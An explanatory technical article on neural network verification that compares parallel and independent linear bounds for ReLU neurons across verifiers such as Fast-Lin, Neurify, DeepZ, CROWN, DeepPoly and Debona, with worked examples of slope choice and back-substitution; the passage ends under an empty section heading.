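# Parallel and independent linear bounds in neural network verification

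## What a verifier computes, and when two bounds are parallel

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some set. Many verifiers do this by placing two straight lines around each nonlinear neuron, one never below the neuron's output and one never above it. Some methods require the lines to be parallel, while others let their slopes differ. The choice affects how many true properties a verifier can prove and how long the proofs take.

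The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that researchers verify this narrow property because it has an exact definition. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly.

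### The robustness question

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

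Suppose each pixel of an image that the network classifies correctly can move up or down, independently of the others, by at most a small amount ε. The resulting images form the input region, called an "L∞ ball" of radius ε in the literature. Testing cannot establish whether the network gives the same answer on all of them, because there are too many to run. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the verifier DeepPoly, point out that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even with only two permitted values per pixel, there would be 2^784 images to run.

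A verifier therefore works with margins. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The network is robust on the region if every margin, of which there are nine for ten digits, stays above zero throughout it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, express this as minimising the margin over all inputs in the region and all rivals. A proven positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to show robustness, so the verifier doesn't need the exact value.

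The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so a verifier can subtract the rival's row of weights from the correct class's row and bound the difference as a single output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), who introduced the method CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that this is better than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. A verifier can handle other properties that are linear in the outputs the same way, by folding them into the last layer's weights.

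Some papers instead report the largest ε that a method can certify. A binary search finds this value by computing the margins for a trial ε, then raising ε if the proof succeeds and lowering it if the proof fails. The result is a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

Finding that distance exactly is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. Their result applies when distance is measured by adding up the changes to all the pixels. Fast verifiers instead compute bounds with no guarantee of how close they are to the exact distance.

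### Soundness, and what a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if its positive answers are always right. For a method that computes ranges, the computed range must contain every value the network can produce on the region, though it may also contain values the network cannot produce there.

Suppose the true smallest margin is 0.3. A sound verifier may return a lower bound of 0.2, which proves robustness, or −0.1, which proves nothing even though the network is robust. It cannot return 0.4, because overestimating the range can only push the lower bound down. A loose method may therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust, but it will never produce a false proof. When the lower bound is negative, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write in *Fast and Complete*, "No conclusion can be drawn". Either the property is false or the bounds were too loose to show that it is true.

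The field's annual competition penalizes a wrong answer much more than a failure to answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules: a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

A sound method can still have an unsound implementation. Computers round their arithmetic, and a lower bound rounded up may exceed the true value. The verifier ReluVal (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*) deals with this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Programming errors can also make an implementation unsound. When Brix and Noll (2020), in *Debona*, reimplemented part of an earlier verifier, Neurify, they found that in two of 7,000 analyses the original had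 reported "no adversarial example" although one provably existed.

### Intervals and symbolic bounds

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic. The verifier gives each input a lower and an upper bound, then computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. Wang and colleagues prove in the ReluVal paper that the final interval always contains the true range. Shrinking the interval that goes into a weighted sum or a ReLU never extends the interval that comes out. A single point in the input region has zero-width intervals, so its output must lie inside the interval computed for the whole region.

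These intervals are often far too wide. Brix and Noll give a small example. Let a lie between 0 and 1, and compute a − 0.5a:

- By intervals: [0, 1] − 0.5 · [0, 1] = [0, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1].
- Symbolically: a − 0.5a = 0.5a, which lies in [0, 0.5].

The interval calculation gives a range three times as wide as the true one. Its lower end, −0.5, would require a to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not track that both terms contain the same variable, which the literature calls the dependency problem. The symbolic calculation keeps the formula, cancels terms where possible, and puts in numbers only at the end.

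The loss can determine whether verification succeeds. In a toy network from the ReluVal paper, the inputs are the distance x of an approaching aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, so the output's bounds are [0, 22] and the proof fails. Subtracting the expressions symbolically gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], so the proof succeeds.

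### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and linear bounds

The symbolic calculation was exact in that example because both hidden sums were positive for every permitted input, so the ReLUs had no effect. In general, a verifier first computes, for each neuron, a pre-activation range [l, u] that contains the sum z before the ReLU. There are three cases, depending on the signs of l and u.

- If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged.
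- If u is at most 0, the ReLU returns 0 for the whole region.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU bends somewhere inside the range, and no single linear formula describes it.

Neurons in the first two cases are stable, and a symbolic method handles them without error. A neuron in the third case is unstable. The label depends on the computed range, not the true one, so a loose range in an early layer can make a later neuron count as unstable even though its true input never changes sign. That neuron then introduces error of its own, which can loosen the ranges in the layers after it.

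At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0 and, if the upper formula can go negative, replaces the upper formula with its largest value. This is sound, but a formula replaced by a constant no longer depends on the inputs, so its terms can't cancel with others later.

Linear bounds keep part of the dependence of the ReLU's output on its input z. They are two linear functions of z, one never below the ReLU on [l, u] and one never above it. For a neuron with the range [−2, 2], the line 0.5z + 1 is a valid upper bound because it touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. The line 0.5z is a valid lower bound because it lies on or below the ReLU everywhere. Both bounds are formulas in z, and z is a formula in the earlier neurons, so the verifier can carry the dependence back towards the network's inputs.

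Those two lines have the same slope and differ only by the constant 1, so they are parallel bounds. (The term is unrelated to parallel computing, which the same papers often discuss.) We can also keep the upper line and replace the lower one with the flat line 0, which is a valid lower bound because a ReLU never returns a negative number. The slopes are then 0.5 and 0. These are independent bounds because the lower slope can be chosen separately from the upper one.

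A verifier that computes such bounds once and stops is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true property. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. According to *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, the paper by Singh, Gehr and colleagues on the verifier DeepZ, incomplete verifiers scale better, but complete ones avoid false alarms.

Many complete verifiers run an incomplete one as a subroutine. In branch and bound, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into the case where its input is positive and the case where it is not. It then computes bounds for each case, in which that neuron no longer needs an approximation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN's bounds and an optimised version of them, and returns "unknown" if these fail. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN,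 builds on the same family of bounds but adds branch and bound, according to Ladner and colleagues.

### Three meanings of "decoupled"

Brix and Noll named their tool Debona for "decoupled boundary network analysis". Bounds can be decoupled in at least three ways, and a method may decouple them in only one.

The upper and lower lines around a single neuron may have different slopes. This is what "independent bounds" means above, and it is the sense that separates the two families of methods.

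After a few layers, a neuron's input z has two formulas in terms of the network's inputs, one bounding it from below and one from above. Each formula has its own minimum and maximum over the input region, giving four numbers in total. ReluVal already kept two formulas in April 2018, and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes its data structure as a pair of symbolic bounds. For ReluVal's successor, Neurify, Wang, Pei and colleagues first write the relaxation with all four numbers and a separate slope for each formula in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). They then simplify to one formula with one range [l, u] and one slope.

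Brix and Noll note that, as a result, Neurify's upper and lower formulas are "separated only by some scalar". Suppose the lower formula ranges from −3 to 1 and the upper one, which is the same formula plus 2, ranges from −1 to 3. Neurify scales both by the same factor, computed from only the outermost numbers, −3 and 3, so the bounds are looser than necessary. Debona relaxes each formula using its own minimum and maximum. CROWN and DeepPoly use a single range [l, u] per neuron, but the slopes of their upper and lower bounds still differ.

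**Different lower slopes for different outputs.** The lower line that gives the tightest bound on one quantity in a network may give a loose bound on another. When a verifier works back from an output, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines whether it uses the neuron's upper or lower line. If the lines are parallel, the slope is the same either way, so a single table of slopes works for every output. Otherwise, the slope can vary with the output. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) shows this in matrix form. Fast-Lin's slope matrix is constant once the ranges are known, while CROWN's needs an extra index for the output.

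Still, CROWN bounds a neuron with the same pair of lines for every output, and only the choice between them varies. In the method now known as α-CROWN, Xu and colleagues treat each unstable neuron's lower slope as a free number between 0 and 1 and optimise it for each bound, so the lower and upper bounds on the same output can use different lower lines.

### Which methods use which

Three methods from 2018 use parallel lines, which their designers arrived at in different ways. Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the slope u/(u − l), so the upper and lower bounds on the output share most of their terms. Neurify's designers arrived at the same slope through the simplification described above, and they call the work of Weng and colleagues concurrent and similar.

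DeepZ's bounds must be parallel because it represents the possible values of the neurons as a zonotope, a set in which every neuron is a linear function of shared noise variables that each range from −1 to 1. To cover an unstable ReLU, DeepZ multiplies the input by a slope and adds a constant and one new noise variable. Moving that variable from −1 to 1 shifts the line up without tilting it, so the upper and lower bounds have the same slope. Singh and colleagues chose the slope that minimizes the area between the bounds, which is the same slope Fast-Lin uses.

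In November 2018, CROWN dropped the restriction. Its general theorem allows each neuron's upper and lower slopes to differ. For ReLU, Zhang and colleagues propose a lower slope of either 0 or 1, depending on the range. The two lines are then never parallel for an unstable neuron, because its upper slope, u/(u − l), lies strictly between 0 and 1. They write that "Fast-Lin is a special case under our framework", obtained by setting the lower slope equal to the upper one.

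DeepPoly, published in January 2019, also pairs the sloping upper line with a lower line of slope 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues started from the smallest convex region around the ReLU, a triangle with two lower edges. They kept only one lower edge because carrying both through many layers could make the number of constraints grow very rapidly.

CROWN and DeepPoly are thus not parallel-bound methods for ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues later grouped Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify as methods whose lower line has the same slope as the upper one, and described CROWN and DeepPoly as lifting that restriction. Two other overviews, *SoK* (2020) and *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), make the same distinction between Fast-Lin and CROWN. However, DeepPoly's bounds for sigmoid and tanh are parallel in one case.

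Brix and Noll introduced Debona in 2020, starting from Neurify. They observed that when the two bounds are parallel, changing the slope of the lower bound also changes the upper bound. Making the bounds independent let them replace a poor lower bound with zero and keep the upper bound as it was. On the page for Debona's code, they say that the idea was "independently previously published" in the DeepPoly paper, which a reader of the Debona paper alone might not realize. The code on that page is now a modified version of another verifier, VeriNet.

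| Method | Date | Slopes of the two lines at an unstable ReLU | Numerical ranges | Lower slope for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 2018 | Same | One per neuron | Fixed |
| Neurify | 2018 | Same | One per neuron | Fixed |
| DeepZ | 2018 | Same | One per neuron | Fixed |
| CROWN | November 2018 | Different | One per neuron | Fixed |
| DeepPoly | January 2019 | Different | One per neuron | Fixed |
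| Debona | 2020 | Different | One per formula | Fixed |
| α-CROWN | 2020 | Free to differ | One per neuron | Tuned for each bound |

Some verifiers still use the older zonotope family, even though methods with independent slopes are available. In the 2026 competition, the third-placed tool, PyRAT, and the sixth, CORA, both relied on zonotopes. Ladner and colleagues report that the runner-up, vibecheck, combined zonotope analysis with slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN.

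## Choosing the two lines for a ReLU neuron

An unstable neuron has a pre-activation range [l, u] with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises with slope 1 to height u. A verifier has to bound this graph with one straight line above it and one below. One upper line is better than all others, and Fast-Lin, Neurify, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and Debona all use it. They differ mainly in the lower line.

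### The upper line

The best upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The ReLU returns 0 at z = l and u at z = u, so the line has slope s = u/(u − l) and formula s(z − l). Since l is negative, u − l is larger than u, so s lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Singh and colleagues prove in the DeepPoly paper that this line is never below the ReLU. When z is negative, the ReLU returns 0, and s(z − l) is at least 0 because z is at least l. When z is 0 or more, the ReLU returns z, so we need to show that z ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling zu leaves −zl ≤ −ul, which is true because −l is positive and z is at most u.

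No valid upper line can be lower than the joining line anywhere in the range. A valid line must have a height of at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it is on or above the joining line at both ends. Because both lines are straight, the same is true in between. Zhang and colleagues also list steeper lines through the same left end as valid upper bounds, but these are looser everywhere to the right of l.

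Two points are therefore enough to check an upper line. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses this in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. To show that an upper line is valid, the prover shows only that it equals the ReLU at l and u.

### The family of lower lines

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. For negative z, the ReLU returns 0 and αz is at most 0. For positive z, the ReLU returns z and αz is at most z. A slope above 1 would put the line above the ReLU for positive z, and a negative slope would put it above the ReLU for negative z.

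These lines all pass through the origin, and we can ignore other lower lines because one of these is always at least as tight. A lower line cannot pass above the origin, because the ReLU is 0 there. If it passes below the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, moving it up to the origin keeps it valid and makes it tighter. If its slope is greater than 1, the line z is at least as high everywhere on the range, and if its slope is negative, the same is true of the flat line 0. So only the lower slope, α, is left to choose.

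Unlike the upper line, the lower line has no single best choice. Any two candidates cross at the origin, so the one that is higher for positive z is lower for negative z. With α = 0, the lower line matches the ReLU for negative z but is too low by z for positive z. Raising α reduces the error for positive z and increases it for negative z, until at α = 1 the line is exact for positive z and too low for negative z.

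Setting α = s makes the two lines parallel. They are then s(z − l) and sz, and the vertical distance between them is −sl, or u|l|/(u − l), across the whole range. Weng and colleagues write that they chose this pair for Fast-Lin because it makes the computation efficient. They also note that a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter leads to the same layer-by-layer procedure, although Wong and Kolter derived theirs differently, from the dual of a linear program.

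### Why not keep both lower edges

The lines with slopes 0 and 1 are the two lower edges of the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. Every other lower line αz is a weighted average of the two, with weight α on z and 1 − α on 0. Keeping both edges would give a tighter bound than any single line, since the verifier could use whichever edge is higher at each point.

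Keeping two lower bounds for each ReLU neuron becomes a problem when the verifier substitutes them into the next layer. Singh and colleagues show this with a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so both have the range [−2, 2], and a neuron in the next layer adds their ReLU outputs. If each output has two lower bounds, 0 and the neuron's own input, the sum has four: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁.

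A weighted sum with p positive coefficients can have 2^p lower bounds, and one with n negative coefficients can have 2^n upper bounds. Fifty unstable neurons with positive weights would give one neuron in the next layer more than a quadrillion lower bounds. DeepPoly avoids this by keeping a single lower line per neuron.

A linear-programming solver can handle the whole triangle because it treats the edges as constraints and doesn't multiply them out. Wang and colleagues describe a 2017 verifier by Ehlers that works this way. This approach requires running a solver, whereas the substitution methods need only a formula.

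### Choosing by area

CROWN and DeepPoly both choose α by making an area as small as possible. The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range, so the gap between the two lines there is simply the error of the lower line. That gap is α|l| at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u. The region between the lines is a trapezium on its side, with an area equal to its width times the average of the two end gaps:

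A(α) = ½(u − l) · [α|l| + (1 − α)u]

Putting in the three slopes of interest gives:

- for α = 0, an area of 0.5u(u − l);
- for α = 1, an area of 0.5|l|(u − l);
- for α = s, an area of u|l|, because both end gaps equal u|l|/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation has a base of |l| along the flat part of the ReLU and a height of u, so its area is 0.5u|l|, half that of the parallel relaxation.

The area A(α) is linear in α, with derivative ½(u − l)(|l| − u). It is therefore smallest at α = 1 when u > |l| and at α = 0 when u < |l|. An intermediate slope such as s never gives a smaller area than both α = 0 and α = 1. When u = |l|, every slope from 0 to 1 gives the same area.

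The saving over parallel lines depends on how lopsided the range is. The better of the two end slopes gives an area of 0.5 · min(u, |l|) · (u + |l|). Dividing by u|l| gives the ratio

½ · (1 + min(u, |l|) / max(u, |l|)),

which is 1 when u = |l| and approaches ½ as one end of the range gets close to zero. So the 0-or-1 rule never gives a larger area than the parallel pair, and at best it gives almost as small an area as the triangle.

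A neuron with l = −4 and u = 1 has the upper line 0.2(z + 4) and the parallel lower line 0.2z. A neuron with l = −2 and u = 2 has the upper line 0.5(z + 2) and the parallel lower line 0.5z. The errors in the table are the vertical distances from the lower line up to the ReLU.

| Range | Lower slope α | Error at l | Error at u | Larger error | Sum of errors | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
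| [−4, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| [−4, 1] | 0.2 (parallel) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| [−4, 1] | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| [−2, 2] | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.5 (parallel) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On [−4, 1], replacing the parallel lower line with the flat one reduces the area from 4 to 2.5, compared with 2 for the triangle. The other end slope, α = 1, gives an area of 10. On [−2, 2], all three lower lines give an area of 4, twice that of the triangle, so they can't be ranked by area.

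Zhang and colleagues state the rule for CROWN as α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. They measure the area between the lower line and the ReLU, while Singh and colleagues measure the area between the two lines. The two areas always differ by 0.5u|l|, the area between the ReLU and the fixed upper line, so the same slope minimises both. The published rules differ only when u = |l|, where CROWN sets the slope to 1 and DeepPoly sets it to 0.

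With slope 1, DeepPoly also has to record l as the neuron's smallest possible output, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. This is because the line z goes down to l, and Singh and colleagues require the recorded interval to contain every value that the two lines allow, a rule they rely on to keep the later steps efficient.

*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) credits DeepPoly with discovering that a smaller area can give more precise results, although the CROWN paper had used the same criterion two months earlier. It also relates the smallest area to the heights of the lines at the midpoint of the range. This gives a quick way to remember the rule for a ReLU, which is that the lower line should be as high as possible at (l + u)/2, so its slope is 1 if the midpoint is positive and 0 if it is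 negative.

### Choosing by the largest error

Wang and colleagues used a different standard for Neurify. They wanted the largest vertical distance between each line and the ReLU to be as small as possible. For a lower line αz, the error grows from 0 at the origin to α|l| at one end and (1 − α)u at the other. Raising α increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of them is smallest when they are equal:

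α|l| = (1 − α)u, which gives α = u/(u + |l|) = s.

This is the parallel line. Its largest error is m = u|l|/(u − l), the same as the upper line's largest error, which occurs at z = 0.

Their proof covers all straight lines, including those that miss the origin. Suppose a lower line had an error smaller than m everywhere. It would then be above −m at l and above u − m at u. Its height at 0 is the average of its heights at l and u, weighted by u/(u − l) and |l|/(u − l) respectively, so it is greater than −m + u|l|/(u − l), which is 0. But the ReLU is 0 at that point, so the line could not be a lower bound.

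Parallel lines are optimal by Neurify's standard, so they don't need to be justified as a computational shortcut. They also improve on ReluVal's constant upper bound u, whose error can be as large as u. On [−2, 2], the maximum error is 2 for the constant bound and 1 for the sloping line. On [−4, 1], it is 1 for the constant bound and 0.8 for the sloping line.

DeepZ minimises area and gets the same slope, because its two lines must be parallel. The gap between parallel lines is constant, so the area is the gap times the width of the range, and minimising one also minimises the other. Minimising the gap and minimising the area can lead to different slopes only when each line's slope can be chosen independently.

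On [−4, 1], the parallel line has a slightly smaller largest error than the flat line (0.8 against 1) but a considerably larger area (4 against 2.5). On [−2, 2], the areas are equal, and the parallel line has half the largest error of either alternative. Choosing by area and breaking ties by largest error would select the parallel line on this interval, but neither CROWN nor DeepPoly uses this rule.

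### Zero bounding

Brix and Noll object that Neurify's standard depends only on the larger of the two end errors. For Debona, they minimise the sum of both errors, so a small increase in one is acceptable if the other falls by more.

Their derivation starts from the lower formula for a neuron's input, written in terms of the network's inputs. Call it D, and let its smallest and largest values over the input region be D_min and D_max, with zero in between. The ReLU of D ranges from 0 to D_max. A new lower bound αD ranges from αD_min to αD_max, so the sum of the end errors is

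(0 − αD_min) + (D_max − αD_max) = D_max − α(D_min + D_max).

D_max does not depend on α, so minimising the sum means maximising α(D_min + D_max). The best α is 1 when D_min + D_max is positive and 0 when it is negative. Debona therefore leaves the lower formula unchanged when its minimum and maximum sum to zero or more, and otherwise replaces it with the constant 0. Brix and Noll call this replacement zero bounding.

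For a formula D that ranges from −4 to 1, the sum of the endpoints is −3, so Debona uses 0 as the lower bound. Neurify's lower bound would be 0.2D, which ranges from −0.8 to 0.2. Using 0 instead raises the minimum by 0.8 and lowers the maximum by 0.2. If D ranges from −1 to 4, Debona keeps D as the lower bound, which has an error of 1 at the bottom of the range and none at the top. Neurify's 0.8D has an error of 0.8 at both ends.

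For a given range, this rule is the same as CROWN's, even in a tie. The area is half the width of the range times the sum of the end errors, which is the expression in square brackets in the area formula. Since the width doesn't depend on α, the same slopes minimise both the sum and the area.

The lower bound is tighter only by Brix and Noll's measure, although they describe the result as a proof that a tighter one exists. The constant 0 is below 0.2D wherever D is positive, and they write that minimising the sum can reduce one error by increasing the other.

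All three standards measure the lines for one neuron in isolation, but a verifier needs a good bound on the final margin. Slope 1 is nearly exact if the inputs that determine the margin put z near u, and slope 0 is exact if they put z near l. The parallel line is exact only at the origin, but it limits the loss in both cases. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that the smallest area does not always give the most precise result, and on some networks the parallel line gives the better final bound.

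The 0-or-1 rule is still in use in 2026, often as a starting point. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), α-CROWN starts from CROWN's slopes and adjusts them to tighten the final bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no adjustment steps.

### Relaxing each formula over its own range

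Debona's independent bounds also help with the upper line. Let E be the upper formula for a neuron's input z, so that D ≤ z ≤ E. The slope s depends on l and u, so it matters whether the verifier takes them from one formula or from both.

Suppose E ranges from −1 to 2, and D has a minimum of −2. Neurify takes the outermost values as a joint range, [−2, 2], which gives the upper bound (1/2)(E + 2). Debona uses only the range of E, so the slope is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and the upper bound is (2/3)(E + 1).

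The second bound is valid because the ReLU never decreases. Since z is at most E, ReLU(z) is at most ReLU(E), and the line over [−1, 2] is never below ReLU(E). This argument does not use the minimum of D.

Neurify's bound minus Debona's is (2 − E)/6. This is 0 at E = 2 and positive everywhere else on the range, so Debona's line is tighter except at E = 2. Debona's bound is 0 at E = −1 and 2/3 at E = 0, while Neurify's is 0.5 and 1. Unlike zero bounding, which reduces one error but increases another, Debona's choice doesn't loosen the bound anywhere.

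The gain can be larger when E is never negative. Suppose E ranges from 1 to 4 while D goes down to −1. The neuron counts as unstable because of D, and the joint range gives the upper bound (4/5)(E + 1), which is 1.6 at E = 1. Over E's own range, no relaxation is needed, so the upper bound is E itself, which is 1 at that point.

Separate ranges can also change the lower bound. In the first example, let D range from −2 to 1. Then E is D + 1, and the two formulas start out parallel. The minimum and maximum of D sum to −1, so Debona replaces D with 0. If Debona used the joint range [−2, 2], the sum would be 0 and it would keep D.

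Neurify can't use separate ranges here and keep its formulas parallel, because D would get the factor 1/3 and E the factor 2/3.

However, in an appendix to the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues write that the joint-range formula is "not the tightest possible bound" and recommend treating the two formulas independently. They compare the largest errors, which in the example above are 1 for the joint range and 2/3 for separate ranges. Brix and Noll report, based on reimplementing part of the program, that Neurify actually computes with the joint range.

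Brix and Noll also considered using a second formula to bound a neuron's input. The formula that follows the input most closely on average may not have the smallest maximum or the largest minimum. A second formula, looser on average, could therefore give tighter values of l and u, and with them a better upper line. They found no way to compute such formulas without an unreasonable increase in runtime, and left the idea for future research.

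The Debona paper attributes the measured speed-up from decoupling "solely" to zero bounding. Its experiments compare Debona with and without decoupled bounds, so they don't separately measure the effect of relaxing each formula over its own range.

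## Carrying the bounds through the layers

A pair of lines bounds one neuron's output in terms of that neuron's input. A verifier needs a bound on the margin in terms of the network's inputs, so it has to combine the lines of many neurons. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly do this by back-substitution, which starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its linear bounds, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.

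### Back-substitution step by step

To find a lower bound on a quantity such as a margin, the verifier proceeds as follows.

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU's output by one of its two lines: the lower line if its coefficient is positive, the upper line if its coefficient is negative. Replace a stable ReLU's output by its input or by zero, which is exact.
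3. Replace each neuron's input by the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms so that every neuron in the previous layer has a single coefficient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the only variables left are the network's inputs.
5. Take the smallest value of the resulting formula over the input region. This last step is concretisation.

For an upper bound, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2 and takes the largest value in step 5.

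The sign matters in step 2 because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If a ReLU's output y is at most 0.5z + 1, then −3y is at least −1.5z − 3, so the upper line for y gives a lower bound on −3y. In general, let a be the coefficient of an unstable neuron's output, with s = u/(u − l) as before and lower slope α. The term ay then becomes

- aαz, if a is positive;
- as(z − l), if a is negative.

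Each replacement lowers the formula's value or leaves it unchanged, so the final formula never exceeds the original quantity. All of the error comes from step 2. In matrix form, step 3 multiplies the row of coefficients by the layer's weights and adds the biases to the constant.

The verifier picks each neuron's line by the sign of its collected coefficient, not by the signs of the network's weights. An early neuron may reach the output along many paths, some with positive products of weights and some with negative, and the verifier adds these products before it picks a line. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, extend this to networks whose layers branch and rejoin. Their algorithm handles a node only after every node that uses its output. They compare the procedure to backpropagation, which computes gradients during training.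 Both visit the layers in reverse order, but back-substitution passes linear bounds between layers instead of derivatives.

Step 2 also requires a pre-activation range for every ReLU. Weng and colleagues obtain these ranges by applying the same procedure to each neuron, layer by layer. The sums in the first hidden layer are already formulas in the inputs, so concretising them gives exact ranges. Those ranges determine the first layer's lines, which the verifier uses to compute the second layer's ranges, and so on up to the output. Li and colleagues describe this as the simplest and tightest way to get the ranges. Interval arithmetic takes less computation, and the α-CROWN pseudo-code in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* uses it to get initial ranges for every layer, which back-substitution then replaces.

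### Concretisation

Suppose back-substitution ends with the formula a·x + c, where a is a row of coefficients, one per input, and c is a constant. Let the input region contain every x within distance ε of a given input x₀. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme values in closed form:

smallest value = a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q

largest value = a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖_q

The symbol ‖a‖_q is the dual norm, a measure of the size of a that depends on how we measure distance between inputs. If the distance is the Lp norm, then 1/p + 1/q = 1. Three cases are common:

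- When each input can change by up to ε independently (p = ∞), ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.
- For ordinary Euclidean distance (p = 2), it is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- When the changes to all the inputs can add up to at most ε (p = 1), it is the largest absolute value among them.

In the first case, the worst input shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the formula's value. In the third, it shifts only the coordinate with the largest coefficient, by the full amount allowed.

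For example, take the formula −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 with x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1. Its smallest value is −2 when both inputs range over [−1, 1], about −1.71 over the Euclidean ball, and −1.5 when the absolute changes may total at most 1. If the inputs have ranges of different widths, the verifier finds the minimum by substituting the lower end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end for each input with a negative one. None of these calculations requires an optimisation solver.

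### DeepPoly's example network

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first two hidden neurons are the ones they use to show why DeepPoly keeps a single lower line. The full network is:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆
- x₉ = ReLU(x₇) and x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈)
- x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀

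The outputs are x₁₁ and x₁₂, and the property to prove is that x₁₁ is always the larger.

Both x₃ and x₄ range over [−2, 2], so x₅ and x₆ come from unstable neurons. The two ends of the range are equally far from zero, and in that case DeepPoly uses a lower slope of 0. The bounds are therefore 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.

To bound x₇ = x₅ + x₆ from above, the verifier uses both upper lines:

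x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 3 on x₇. Adding the separate ranges of x₅ and x₆, each [0, 2], would have given 4. Both lower lines are 0, so x₇ is at least 0 and its range is [0, 3]. The neuron is stable, so x₉ equals x₇ exactly.

In x₈ = x₅ − x₆, the coefficient of x₆ is negative. The lower bound therefore combines the lower line for x₅ with the upper line for x₆:

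x₈ ≥ 0 − (0.5x₄ + 1) = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 ≥ −2.

The upper bound is 0.5x₃ + 1, which is at most 2. This neuron is unstable, with bounds 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1.

For the property itself, the verifier subtracts one output from the other before it substitutes anything:

x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1 = x₇ + 1 ≥ 1.

The difference is at least 1, which proves the property. The bound is also exact, because x₇ is 0 whenever x₁ = −1.

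### Why the difference must be one expression

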